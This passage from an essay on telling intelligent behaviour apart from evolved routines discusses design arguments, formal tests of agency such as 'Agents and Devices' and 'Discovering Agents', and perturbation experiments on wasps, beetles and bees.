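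The bubbles also raise the possibility that physics partly shapes the comb. In 2004 Christian Pirk and colleagues proposed that bees build rough cylinders and warm the wax until it flows into hexagons. Researchers who filmed bees building comb in 2013 disagreed, because the wax stayed below the necessary temperature and the bees shaped it with their jaws. Nazzi (2016), in *The hexagonal shape of the honeycomb cells depends on the construction behavior*, argues that hexagons can arise only if each round cell already has six equal neighbours, and suggests that a simple building rule produces this arrangement. If Nazzi is right, selection only had to supply a rule for where to start the next cell, rather than the hexagon itself.

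Räz calls the hexagon a "multiply optimal structure", because it solves several different problems, such as dividing a surface with the least wall and packing circles as tightly as possible. Even someone who is certain that the comb was optimised can't tell from its shape which of these problems it was optimised to solve. Räz concludes that explanations of how the bees build are easier to test than explanations of why the result is good, and this seems right.

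### Designers with unknown aims

We know roughly what a comb is for and what a bee can do, but Sober's main objection concerns designers about whom we know nothing. He considers the claim that an intelligent designer made the vertebrate eye. This claim entails that vertebrates have eyes, but so do the claims that evolution or chance made them. To get a more specific prediction from the design hypothesis, we must also assume something about what the designer wanted and was able to do.

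The panda's thumb shows the difficulty. Pandas strip bamboo with a crude spur of bone, and Stephen Jay Gould argued that a truly intelligent designer would have given them something better. Sober thinks creationists have a good reply, which is to ask how Gould knows what the designer wanted. But the reply leaves their own hypothesis without a likelihood. The probability of the thumb under design is an average over the designer's possible aims:

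P(thumb | design) = the sum, over all aims, of P(aim | design) × P(thumb | design with that aim)

Suppose a designer who wanted pandas to eat quickly would give them this thumb with probability 0.01, a designer who wanted them to eat slowly would do so with probability 0.9, and evolution would produce it with probability 0.3. The thumb then favours evolution over the first designer by 30 to 1, but favours the second designer over evolution by 3 to 1. Without a probability for each aim, we can't calculate the average probability of the thumb given design, so the likelihood ratio between design and evolution is undefined.

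Working out the designer's aim from the thumb itself doesn't help. If we assume the designer wanted whatever we find, every product fits the hypothesis perfectly and none can test it. Sober contrasts this with predicting an eclipse, which requires the positions of the sun, moon and earth as well as the laws of optics. Astronomers have evidence for those positions that doesn't depend on the eclipse or on the laws being tested. Sober finds no comparable evidence about the aims of an unknown designer.

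The article *Where the design argument goes wrong* replies that this restriction is too strict, because it would also forbid clearly valid everyday reasoning. On this view, we can test the design argument for organisms, and it fails because it conflicts with the evidence and doesn't unify the facts. The reply has some merit, since archaeologists identify carved objects without knowing what they were for. But they know a good deal about what people generally want and what hands and tools can do, so most such cases show that the independent knowledge can be quite general, not that we can do without it.

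The hypothesis of selection also gives no particular probability to a thumb or a comb until someone specifies which variants existed and why some did better. Biologists are in a stronger position than the creationists Sober discusses because they can often find this out from living relatives, fossils and measurements of survival.

### The alien machine

A thought experiment Yudkowsky described in 2008 bears on how general the knowledge can be. He imagined landing on an alien planet and finding a gleaming metal machine, with large currents running through its superconducting cables and dozens of perfectly meshed gears turning. In this scenario, he has no idea what the machine is for, but he feels sure that an intelligence made it.

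Yudkowsky explains that the parts solve problems that come up on the way to many different goals. Metal keeps its shape, which helps with any purpose that stays the same for a while. Gears transmit force, whatever it will be used for, while most random shapes would jam or fly apart. In the sum above, cables and gears are fairly probable under a wide range of aims, so the probability of each aim matters much less. He adds that this assumes aims are reasonably stable from one time and place to another. If the aliens wanted something new and random at every moment, nothing they built would be recognisable as a solution.

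This seems to answer part of Sober's objection well. An observer doesn't need to know a designer's particular aim to find cables and gears more probable under design than under chance. But Yudkowsky's readers quickly objected that evolution builds such things too. One listed meshing gears, electrical generators, conductors and gleaming surfaces, all of which living things have. Young planthoppers, for example, have toothed gears at the tops of their hind legs that keep the legs in step when they jump. Evolved and designed things both have to transmit forces, so a solution to a shared problem like this is about as probable under selection as under intelligence.

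Another reader suggested that alien "bees" might assemble the machine by instinct, in which case all such machines should look much alike. That similarity would be weak evidence of instinct, since factories also make identical machines. A more useful suggestion from the same discussion was to look at the materials. Organisms use metals but don't smelt them, because smelting takes far more heat than their surroundings provide. A smelted part points to a builder who used a furnace and went through other steps that looked useless in themselves for the sake of a later result. Selection has great difficulty producing a sequence like this, but planthoppers evolved gears, so it's hard to be sure what no organism could make.

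In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram proposes a different sign. He observes that most things people make look simple, while most things in nature look irregular and intricate. He thinks this is because people usually have to foresee what a thing will do to know whether it will serve their purpose, so they keep to forms they can predict, while nature has no such constraint. This may well explain why a bridge looks simpler than a tree, but the rule has exceptions. Wolfram himself mentions crystals, bubbles and animal horns, and the honeycomb, which looks simple and regular, is another. People can also produce something as intricate as anything in nature if they improve a design by testing it without predicting what it will do.

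### Traces of history and foresight

Selection and foresight differ in how likely they are to produce four features of a finished thing: inherited detours, appearance too sudden for selection, solutions shared by unrelated lineages, and provision for conditions that have never occurred. These features should therefore be better at distinguishing the two, although all four can mislead.

The best-known inherited detour is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the larynx (voice box). It runs down past the larynx into the chest, loops around a large artery near the heart, and comes back up the neck. According to McGill University, the detour is 10 cm in humans, and the nerve is nearly 5 metres long in large giraffes. Wedel (2012) explains in *A monument of inefficiency* that the nerve appears early in the embryo, before the neck develops. As the neck forms, the larynx and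 the artery move apart, with the nerve still hooked around the artery. All living tetrapods (the four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants) share this route, so extinct ones probably had it too. The longest-necked dinosaurs, with necks of 14 metres, would have needed nerve cells at least 28 metres long.

Selection could easily produce such a route. Each ancestor of the giraffe inherited a working nerve, and a slightly longer neck needed only a slightly longer loop. Moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a different plan for the embryo. An engineer starting afresh would run the nerve straight to the larynx. Defenders of design have looked for uses for the loop, but *The recurrent laryngeal nerve as evidence for evolution* (2019), on the website Why Evolution Is True, objects that such a use wouldn't explain why there is no direct branch as well.

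But a detour may be less wasteful than it looks. Wedel notes that the same nerve also sends branches to the oesophagus and trachea, so not all of its length in the neck is useless. The vertebrate eye is a similar case. Its light-sensitive cells face away from the light, and the optic nerve has to pass through the retina, leaving a blind spot. *Paleomimetics*, an article on design inspired by fossils, lists the blind spot among the imperfections left by evolution. But *In vivo cellular-resolution imaging of retina*, a review, cites evidence that retinal cells called Müller cells may guide light through the retina. If they do, the backward arrangement impairs vision less than one would expect from a diagram.

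Intelligent makers leave detours too. A programmer who patches a twenty-year-old program keeps parts that nobody would write today, and the streets of an old city may still bend around walls that are gone. A detour is evidence that the thing developed from earlier versions, so it favours selection only over a designer who could start afresh. A giraffe's looped nerve also has no bearing on whether the giraffe can work out how to reach a branch.

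Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several such clues is valid only if the clues are independent under each hypothesis. Two independent clues with ratios of 10 give a combined ratio of 100. Humans, giraffes and lizards all inherited their looped nerves from a common ancestor, so counting them as three independent clues would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

If a pattern appeared in far fewer generations than selection needs, selection is very unlikely to have produced it. But the observer may have dated its appearance wrongly or be thinking of the wrong process. A resistant strain may seem to arise in a hospital within days when in fact a few resistant cells were there before anyone used the drug, or the bacteria received the gene from another species. Even when the date is right, rapid appearance rules out only one kind of selection at a time, and the observer needs a good record of what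 came before.

The third feature depends on people's ability to move an idea between things that have no common ancestry. Boats, cars and telephones all have satellite navigation, though none descends from another. Animals mostly get their genes from their parents, so their shared solutions usually follow the family tree. A solution that appears in two distant branches and nowhere between them might therefore suggest that somebody copied it.

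Or it might suggest that both lineages faced the same problem. *Honey bees and social wasps reach convergent architectural solutions to nest-building problems* presents measurements of 22,745 cells built by five species of honey bee and five of wasp. The two lineages have evolved separately for 179 million years and developed hexagonal combs independently. Some species in both groups build small cells for workers and large ones for reproductive insects, and hexagons of two sizes don't fit together neatly. All the species studied dealt with this in the same two ways. They built some cells of intermediate size and some pairs of non-hexagonal cells, and these pairs were more common where the two sizes differed more. The researchers' simple geometric model predicts the pairs and how often they occur, so the similarity isn't evidence that anyone passed on the idea.

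Likeness is better evidence of copying when it extends to details that the problem doesn't determine. If two maps of a town contain the same invented street, one mapmaker probably copied the other, but accurate maps will share the real streets anyway. Octopus and vertebrate eyes are both built like cameras but differ in such a detail. Oomens (2024), in *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling*, describes how the light-sensitive cells face the light in octopuses and their relatives and face away from it in vertebrates. The shared camera design could come from the shared problem of forming an image. We would expect the retinas to differ if the eyes had separate histories, although a designer with a reason to use both arrangements would also produce that difference. Copying doesn't establish understanding either, since even bacteria pass useful genes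 to unrelated bacteria.

The best sign of foresight would be a feature that prepares for conditions that have never occurred. A new ship carries lifeboats on its first voyage, even if no ship of that design has ever sunk. Selection can prepare a lineage for a new situation only by accident, so a feature that uses a lot of resources and would be useful only in such a situation is very unlikely unless somebody thought ahead.

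It is hard to be sure that the situation is really new, because it must be new to the whole lineage and not just to the individual. A young squirrel buries nuts before its first winter, but its ancestors lived through thousands of winters, so the behaviour need not show foresight. A lineage may also have met a great drought that left no record. The feature may have some everyday use that the observer has missed, as when a bacterial pump for natural poisons happens to expel a new drug. Even a lifeboat on a finished ship may be there because the shipyard copied it from older ships that did sink.

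### Agents and devices

Watching something move gives an observer more evidence than the shape of an object does, even if the observer can't interfere. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the comparison of likelihoods into a calculation for this case. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule linking what it has sensed and done to what it does next, or as an agent, which pursues a goal and mostly chooses the best available step towards it. They give the two kinds of description equal prior probability and calculate how probable the observed steps are under each.

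Their test case is a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. The device can respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 situations, and a complete rule assigns one of four moves to each. That gives 4²⁴, or nearly 300 trillion, possible rules. There are only four possible agents, one for each balloon, and each can have any error rate. The calculation averages over all the rules for the device and over all the goals and error rates for the agent.

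In one run, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. The researchers report each description's negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the steps, so a lower number means a better fit. It is 18.16 for the device and 11.31 for the agent. Both descriptions gave this exact path a very low probability, about 13 in a billion for the device and 12 in a million for the agent. The comparison depends on the difference of 6.85, and e^6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent.

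When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the result is reversed. The device scores 18.01 and the agent 37.48, which is more than 200 million to 1 in favour of the device. A circling triangle keeps returning to the same few situations and makes the same move in each. The device description gives that move a probability of 1/4 the first time a situation occurs, 2/5 the second time, 1/2 the third, and so on, so it soon predicts the circles well. The agent description predicts them poorly because most of these steps would be errors for an agent on its way to a balloon.

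Other runs show how much the result depends on what the observer assumes beforehand. In one, the triangle sets out for one balloon and then turns towards another. If the observer assumes that agents keep a single goal, the agent description scores 92.14 and loses to the device description, which scores 64.49 (lower is better). If agents may occasionally change goals, the agent description scores 30.30 and wins easily. The path is the same in both cases, so the change in result illustrates Sober's point about assumptions.

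The method also cannot reject both descriptions. When the triangle moves at random for 100 steps, both fit about equally badly, at 141.64 and 144.11, yet the calculation still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. A triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall is also classified as a device, but the calculation did not include an agent that wanted to avoid walls, because that was not one of the four goals.

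In the odds of 940 to 1, "agent" means only that describing the system by a goal predicts its steps better than the available rules do, so the odds don't favour intelligence over selection. Orseau and colleagues say that even a purely reactive system can count as an agent. Their example is a part of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, that can play well without looking ahead at possible moves. A full mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple.

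An evolved reflex can therefore count as an agent. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl down the beach to the water, and an observer who didn't know how they did it could predict their paths well by supposing that they wanted to reach the sea. They mostly crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach at night is usually over the water. The device in the grid could sense only the cell in front of it, whereas the turtles can see the horizon. If the observer's list of rules included "crawl towards the light", that rule would predict the turtles' paths about as well as the goal does. A method like this may also mistake an accidental fit for a goal. On a beach without artificial light, an observer couldn't tell whether the turtles were heading for the water or the light, however many more of them they watched reach the sea.

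## How to test behaviour in a changed world

An observer can put a bright lamp behind the dunes to test whether hatchling turtles are heading for the water or the light. If they are following light, they will crawl inland, as hatchlings often do on coasts with hotels and street lamps.

On a dark beach, a hatchling that follows light and one that can somehow locate water might each reach the sea 95% of the time, so a successful crawl has a likelihood ratio of 1, as the perfect comb did. The problem is general because selection keeps responses that do well in the usual conditions, where they look much like responses that somebody worked out. With the lamp on, the hatchling that follows light might reach the sea only 5% of the time, while the one that locates water would still reach it 95% of the time. A single crawl to the sea would then favour the water hypothesis by 19 to 1, and a crawl inland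 would favour the light hypothesis by the same amount.

A hatchling that reaches the sea despite the lamp isn't necessarily intelligent. It may have crawled towards the sound of the waves, a response that selection could also have produced. Each change in conditions rules out only the routines that would fail under it. Storms and power cuts sometimes provide a useful test without an experimenter, but they tend to change several things at once, which makes it harder to know what the animal responded to.

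### Reaching the outcome anyway

In a perturbation test, an experimenter changes the conditions, the consequences of an action or the value of its outcome, and records what the system then does. The system shows counterfactual robustness if it still reaches the outcome, and counterfactual adaptation if it changes its behaviour because the old behaviour would now have different consequences. A system can have either property without the other. A commuter whose train doesn't come may take a bus because she works out that it would get her to the office, but get stuck in traffic and not arrive. She has adapted without reaching the outcome. A ball in a valley is robust because it rolls back to the bottom after almost any push, but it doesn't adapt, since the consequences of its motion play no part in how it moves.

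The ball comes from *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), an essay that defines optimisation by robustness. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A team of builders with materials and a blueprint is an optimising system, because if someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back in the morning. A satellite isn't one, because a push sends it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't count either, because it can't retrieve a drop that has got out.

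Yudkowsky's measure in bits depends on how improbable the final result is, whereas Flint looks at whether the process would still have reached that result if it had been disturbed. Flint's criterion is closer to what a test can establish, but it doesn't distinguish agents from other optimising systems, and Flint doesn't intend it to. A tree counts as an optimising system because it keeps growing after losing a branch and may sprout a new trunk from the stump if felled. *Selection vs Control* describes plants as very complex thermostats with no apparent target represented inside them. Flint adds that nobody can divide a tree into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Natural selection may explain how such trees came to exist, but it doesn't drive an individual tree's growth to full height.

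Robustness also comes in degrees. Flint imagines a barrier that stops the ball halfway down the valley, then adds a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the system now withstands more kinds of disturbance. It is also more fragile in one respect, because a single cut wire may disable the robot, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. The number of disturbances a system survives is therefore a poor measure of its intelligence. An inborn routine may survive a great many if the animal's ancestors met them all.

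A more promising sign might be retargetability, Flint's term for how easily a tiny change gives a system a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory would make it carry the ball uphill. No tiny change would make the ball roll to a different place, and someone would have to alter the genes in all of a tree's cells at once to give it differently shaped leaves. Intelligent animals turn the same abilities to many ends, but a thermostat is also retargetable in a small way, because turning its dial gives it a new target.

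### Changing when the consequences change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A policy is the rule that links what a system senses to what it does. The idea is that an agent acts as it does because it expects a certain result, so it would act differently if it knew that the result would change. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

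Kenton and colleagues' example of something that isn't an agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. No rock could block it better, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would run past it. The example is also an objection to Orseau and colleagues' calculation, which uses only what a system actually does and so could credit the rock with a goal. Kenton and colleagues add that a system that makes only one choice between two options produces too little behaviour for a goal to describe it more briefly than a rule does. A test of adaptation still works on such a system, because even a single choice can change.

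They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by moving right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

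P(cheese | choose right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | choose left) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse should choose right. Now suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. The two values swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change should turn left. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right will still go right and get the cheese in 30% of its runs.

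If p is the chance that a step succeeds and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, choosing right beats choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The mouse should go right when this product is positive and left when it is negative.

| Chance the step succeeds (p) | Chance the cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
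| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.14 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no difference |

Many changes are therefore useless as tests. If the experimenter makes the ice less slippery, going right is still the better choice, so a mouse that keeps doing so gives no evidence either way. The same is true if the experimenter moves the cheese and also makes the ice reverse most of the mouse's steps, because the two changes cancel out. If the ice sends the mouse each way half the time, the mouse's choice makes no difference.

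It also matters whether the mouse can find out about the change. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left for a single run, without any sign, the mouse can't know, so running right that time isn't a failure to adapt. Kenton and colleagues call this an object-level intervention because it alters one event. A mechanism intervention alters the rule that produces the events, for example by putting the cheese on the left in most runs from then on. The mouse can then learn the new rule from the results of its runs, and the experimenter measures its behaviour once learning has levelled off.

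A mouse can therefore pass by trial and error. It may go right, go hungry, and gradually switch to the left without ever predicting anything. Both Dennett's Skinnerian creatures and his Popperian ones would pass, so passing is evidence of adaptation within a lifetime but doesn't show whether a world model was involved. Separating the two requires further evidence, such as a record of what the mouse did before it had any results to learn from.

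Kenton and colleagues also explain how to distinguish what an agent wants from what it only uses to get it. A mouse that responds to changes in the ice evidently cares where it ends up, but it may care only because of the cheese. The experimenter can test this by breaking the connection between place and cheese, making the cheese equally likely to be in either square. A mouse that wanted only the cheese would then have no reason to respond to the ice. If it still responds, it has some other reason to prefer one of the squares.

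Another control breaks the connection between the mouse's choice and its position. The experimenter lets the mouse set off and then carries it to a random square, whichever way it went. Once the mouse has learned that its choice has no effect, the location of the cheese shouldn't influence that choice. A mouse that still sets off towards the cheese may be following the smell, but it may also be acting from habit, so this result suggests that it is following the smell but doesn't prove it.

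The paper includes a proof that this kind of experiment, carried out on every variable, correctly identifies all the decisions and goals. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best available policy and never switch without a reason. Real animals get tired, explore and make mistakes, so the method is a good guide to what to vary when testing them, but an experimenter can't conclude much from seeing one mouse change direction once. Without the assumptions, the method may also find decisions where there are none.

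### Where the system ends and how long to wait

When somebody opens a window, a thermostat keeps the room warm by running the heater for longer. Its actions change, but its policy of turning the heater on when the room is cold stays the same. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold and leaves it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent because it doesn't adapt its policy to the change in what its action does.

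If a thermostat's designers had known that the device it controls would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat with the opposite rule. The thermostat therefore fails the test by itself but passes when the process that created it is included. The same is true of most programs trained by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The finished program usually can't change its policy, but training in a different world would have produced a different program. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

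The result depends on what the observer includes in the description. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint, somebody builds a thermometer from it, and the readings are right or wrong. An observer who includes all of this will find that the designer chose the blueprint to get correct readings. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer looks like a decision, since a different temperature scale would have led to a slightly different thermometer. If the observer leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer looks like the goal. None of these descriptions is wrong, but somebody who read only one of them could easily credit the thermometer with the designer's decision.

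Organisms and their lineages raise the same difficulty. A hatchling turtle on a lit beach is like the thermostat with the altered heater. Crawling towards the light used to lead to the water and now leads to a road, but the hatchling still crawls towards the light. Given enough variation and time, selection may eventually produce a lineage whose typical hatchling ignores the lamps and relies on other cues. The lineage would then pass the test, because its behaviour changed when the consequences did, even though every hatchling in it may have failed.

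How long the observer waits matters just as much. A small advantage that can spread through bacteria in 11 days would need thousands of years in sea turtles. Two biologists may both be correct if one reports that a flask of bacteria adapted over a fortnight and the other reports that a single cell did nothing new in ten minutes. To decide whether an individual worked something out, the experimenter has to test that individual within its lifetime.

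One could also tighten the definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version in which systems are aware that their decisions affect the world differently, and adds that an agent must be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. This requirement would probably exclude the lineage of turtles, which gets no information about an untried direction until a hatchling crawls that way. But it also makes the test harder to apply, because an observer can't see a representation the way they can see a change in behaviour.

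### A test procedure

Suppose raccoons get food out of a bin by pulling the handle next to the food. An experimenter wants to know whether they can work out what a handle does. She builds a bin with two compartments and two handles, and puts food in one compartment. Cords cross over behind a clear front, so each handle opens the compartment on the other side. A raccoon that pulls the handle next to the food will open the empty compartment. This experiment is invented, but the steps below also apply to real ones.

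1. Name the outcome before the test. Here it is getting the food, rather than touching the bin or opening something. An experimenter who leaves this until afterwards can count almost anything as success, for example by deciding that a raccoon that fell asleep behind the bin had wanted shelter. Her hypothesis would then fit every result, like the designer whose aims creationists read off from the panda's thumb.

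2. List the conditions in the selection history, and add what the individual has met in its own life. Raccoons have been reaching into holes and turning over stones for a very long time, and a city raccoon may have opened hundreds of bins. Without the list, the experimenter is likely to mistake an old backup routine for a new solution. If a raccoon finds the lid stuck and tries the other side of the bin, it may be doing what its ancestors did with logs. The list will never be complete, so it's safer to choose an arrangement that is very unlikely to have occurred before, such as the crossed cords.

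3. Choose a change outside the list, in which the old response and a worked-out one would differ. If the cords ran straight, pulling the nearest handle would still work, and a raccoon could succeed without noticing that the bin was new. The change also mustn't be so large that the animal can't see or do what is required. Flint points out that every optimising system has limits beyond which it stops working, and a raccoon that can't open a combination lock has shown very little about its intelligence.

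4. Alter the obstacle, the effect of the action or the worth of the outcome, and be clear which it is. A brick on the lid is an obstacle, and it mainly tests robustness. The crossed cords alter the effect of pulling a handle. To alter the worth of the outcome, the experimenter can let the raccoon eat its fill of the same food first. If it pulls handles in order to eat, it should now pull them less. An experimenter who uses only obstacles may discover a very robust routine and never learn whether the consequences make any difference to it. A reader of the essay *Intelligence or Evolution?* raised a related problem about human affairs, where some people want a thing, others try to prevent it, and it happens. Either intelligence or some impersonal process may have decided the matter. The essay's author suggested asking how often cases are this ambiguous, and another reply was that it looks much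 more like intelligence if the same group anticipates its opponents and consistently gets whatever it wants. In an experiment, changing what the animal wants is a way of checking that "whatever".

5. Make sure the system can detect the change. The raccoon needs enough light and time to see the cords before it pulls anything. If it doesn't have them, the experimenter will mistake ignorance for a lack of intelligence. The danger is greatest when the animal has to discover the change from results that partly depend on luck. Consider the mouse on the ice again, after the cheese has moved. An ideal reasoner who started with even odds, and learned only whether each run ended in cheese, would need 10 runs on average before the odds reached 20 to 1 that the cheese had moved. A mouse that still goes right after three runs may be behaving quite sensibly.

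6. Exclude simple cues. The food may smell stronger near one handle, the last raccoon may have left a scent on the handle that worked, and the experimenter may glance at the right answer. She can clean the bin, change the sides at random, and have the test run by somebody who doesn't know which handle is correct. She can also cover the cords in half of the tests. Raccoons that do equally well when they can't see the cords must be using something else. Without these precautions, an animal that follows its nose may get the credit for understanding a mechanism.

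7. Write down what both hypotheses predict, with probabilities. Suppose the old routine would lead a raccoon to pull the far handle in 20% of first attempts, and working out the cords would do so in 70%. If 13 of 20 raccoons pull the far handle, the likelihood ratio is 3.5¹³ × 0.375⁷, or about 12,000 to 1 in favour of working it out. This looks overwhelming until someone suggests that the strange bin confused the raccoons and they guessed. Guessing predicts 50%, and against guessing the same result gives a ratio of only about 2 to 1. More raccoons would help, and so would a bin with more handles, because a guess would then succeed less often. An experimenter who doesn't write the predictions down beforehand can pick the weakest rival after seeing the results, or find that supporters of every hypothesis claim to have expected 13.

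8. Score the first trials separately from later ones. Suppose one raccoon makes 20 attempts. It starts with the old routine, learns from its first attempt, and chooses correctly 70% of the time after that. It will average 13.5 successes, while a raccoon that worked out the cords at the start will average 14. Nobody could tell them apart from their totals. But if 20 raccoons make one attempt each, those with the old routine will average 4 successes and those that work it out will average 14. Even a first success may come from a stock of ready responses that happened to cover the new bin. The later attempts are still worth recording, because a raccoon that starts badly and improves has found a way to the food that nobody supplied, whether or not it predicted anything.

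## What experiments on animals have found

### The digger wasp

A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there and goes inside. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in as food for her young. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a few inches while the wasp was underground. She fetched it back to the entrance and went inside again without it. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in.

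If the visit is an inspection, a wasp who understood its purpose would hardly need to repeat it seconds after leaving the burrow. The behaviour looks like a routine in which each step triggers the next, and philosophers have used it for decades as an example of such a routine. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, compared the wasp to a computer running subroutines in a 1963 book on the brain. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett wrote about the wasp repeatedly over thirty years, partly to ask whether people might be sphexish in a less obvious way.

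Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, checked the sources and found that the retelling left out the wasps that varied their behaviour. Fabre had tried the same test on a second colony of the same species. After two or three displacements, wasps there began to seize the cricket by its antennae and drag it straight in, some sooner than others. The next day, somewhere else, he found wasps that never changed their behaviour. He treated the second colony as the exception without saying why, though the choice suited his view that God had fixed each insect's instincts. Wooldridge's probable source was a popular biology book from 1931, which reports in the same paragraph that an American wasp eventually dragged her prey straight in. Wooldridge left out that result. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

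The entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham studied the American wasp. Gerard Baerends and Walter Teschner later repeated the test on related wasps that hunt caterpillars, and Jane Brockmann included it in a five-year study of one species. The table gives their results as Keijzer reports them.

| Tester | Wasps | What they did when the prey kept moving |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | Always went back inside; one did so 40 times |
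| Fabre | *Sphex flavipennis*, second colony | Took the prey straight in after a few displacements |
| The Peckhams | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | Took it in after four displacements on two days and seven on the last |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Went back inside up to 20 times before taking it in |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Went back inside three or four times at most |
| Brockmann | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 went back inside all 15 times, 10 took it in, 5 gave up searching, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

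Brockmann's test is the most careful of these. She put the prey at 15 places around the entrance, 2 to 8 cm away, in random order, and then put it back where the wasp had left it. The wasps always pulled it in from there, so even those that had gone back inside 15 times were responding to where the prey lay.

Ten wasps broke the loop, so the routine cannot be inescapable. These results are much weaker evidence that the wasps worked anything out. Of the 22 wasps that either completed the procedure or broke the loop, 12 lasted all 15 displacements. A wasp with a 4% chance of dragging the prey in at random after each displacement would last that long in about 54% of cases, which nearly matches Brockmann's result. The same wasp would have about a 20% chance of going back inside forty times in a row. If the wasps had learned that the visit was unnecessary, they should also have broken out sooner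 when tested again, but the Peckhams' wasp took longer on the last day than on the first.

The test also resembles situations that the wasps meet in nature. Brockmann lists six natural reasons why prey may be missing when a wasp comes back up, and Teschner watched wasps on sandy slopes whose caterpillars kept sliding away. Repeating the visit may also be useful, so selection could have favoured the repetition itself. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow to grab the prey, and Brockmann thinks that prey pulled in backwards can easily get stuck.

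One of Teschner's wasps, number 91, lost her caterpillar down a slope six times. On the seventh try she held it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned round. Keijzer treats this as an example of an individual finding a new solution. That may be right, but a single observation can't show that the manoeuvre was new to her species, which had long nested on slopes.

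In another perturbation, Baerends replaced the wasps' burrows with plaster ones that he could open, and changed the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps looked after several nests at once and visited each before deciding how much food to bring. They adjusted their deliveries to what they had found on a single visit, for the rest of that day and even the next. This result is more impressive because it requires a memory for the state of several nests, but all wasps of this species need that memory, and selection could have supplied it.

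Keijzer suggests two reasons why people prefer the simpler story. First, those who think the mind is separate from matter can use it as evidence that insects lack a mind, while those who think the brain is a machine can use it as evidence that apparent intelligence is mechanical. Second, people seem to stop seeing something as an agent once somebody else controls it completely. He presents these as hypotheses about readers, and his correction of the record doesn't depend on them.

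### Beetles and beer bottles

The Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* is a much clearer example of failure. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes males trying to mate with short brown beer bottles. The researchers then placed four bottles on open ground. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed them. One male the researchers found stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. The beer can't have attracted the males. According to WGBH's version of the story (2013), the bottles were long dry and the males didn't gather at the open end.

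Female jewel beetles are large, brown and covered with small dimples that catch the light. Gwynne and Rentz suggest that the bottles' colour, and the reflections from the small bumps on the glass, attracted the males and triggered their sexual behaviour. Without bottles around, a male that approached anything large, brown and shiny would nearly always have found a female.

If a male following this cue would practically always stay, and a male with some further way of recognising females would leave of his own accord at least half the time, then all six staying favours the cue by at least 64 to 1. But the six are only the males that came to the bottles, and others may have flown past. The trial also couldn't establish which feature of the bottle mattered. Testing that would require offering smooth brown bottles and bumpy green ones as well.

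The beetle could not learn that his efforts would produce no offspring, so his persistence isn't a failure to respond to that consequence. He could presumably feel the ants, though, so persisting despite them could be such a failure.

### Honeybees at the join

Unlike the beetle, honeybees adjust their response when conditions change, but researchers disagree about how. Bees usually begin a comb at several separate places, and the pieces grow downwards until they meet, often at different angles or with their cells misaligned. Regular hexagons don't fit at these joins, or where worker cells meet the larger cells for drones (male bees), so researchers can use the joins to test whether bees can do anything other than repeat the standard cell.

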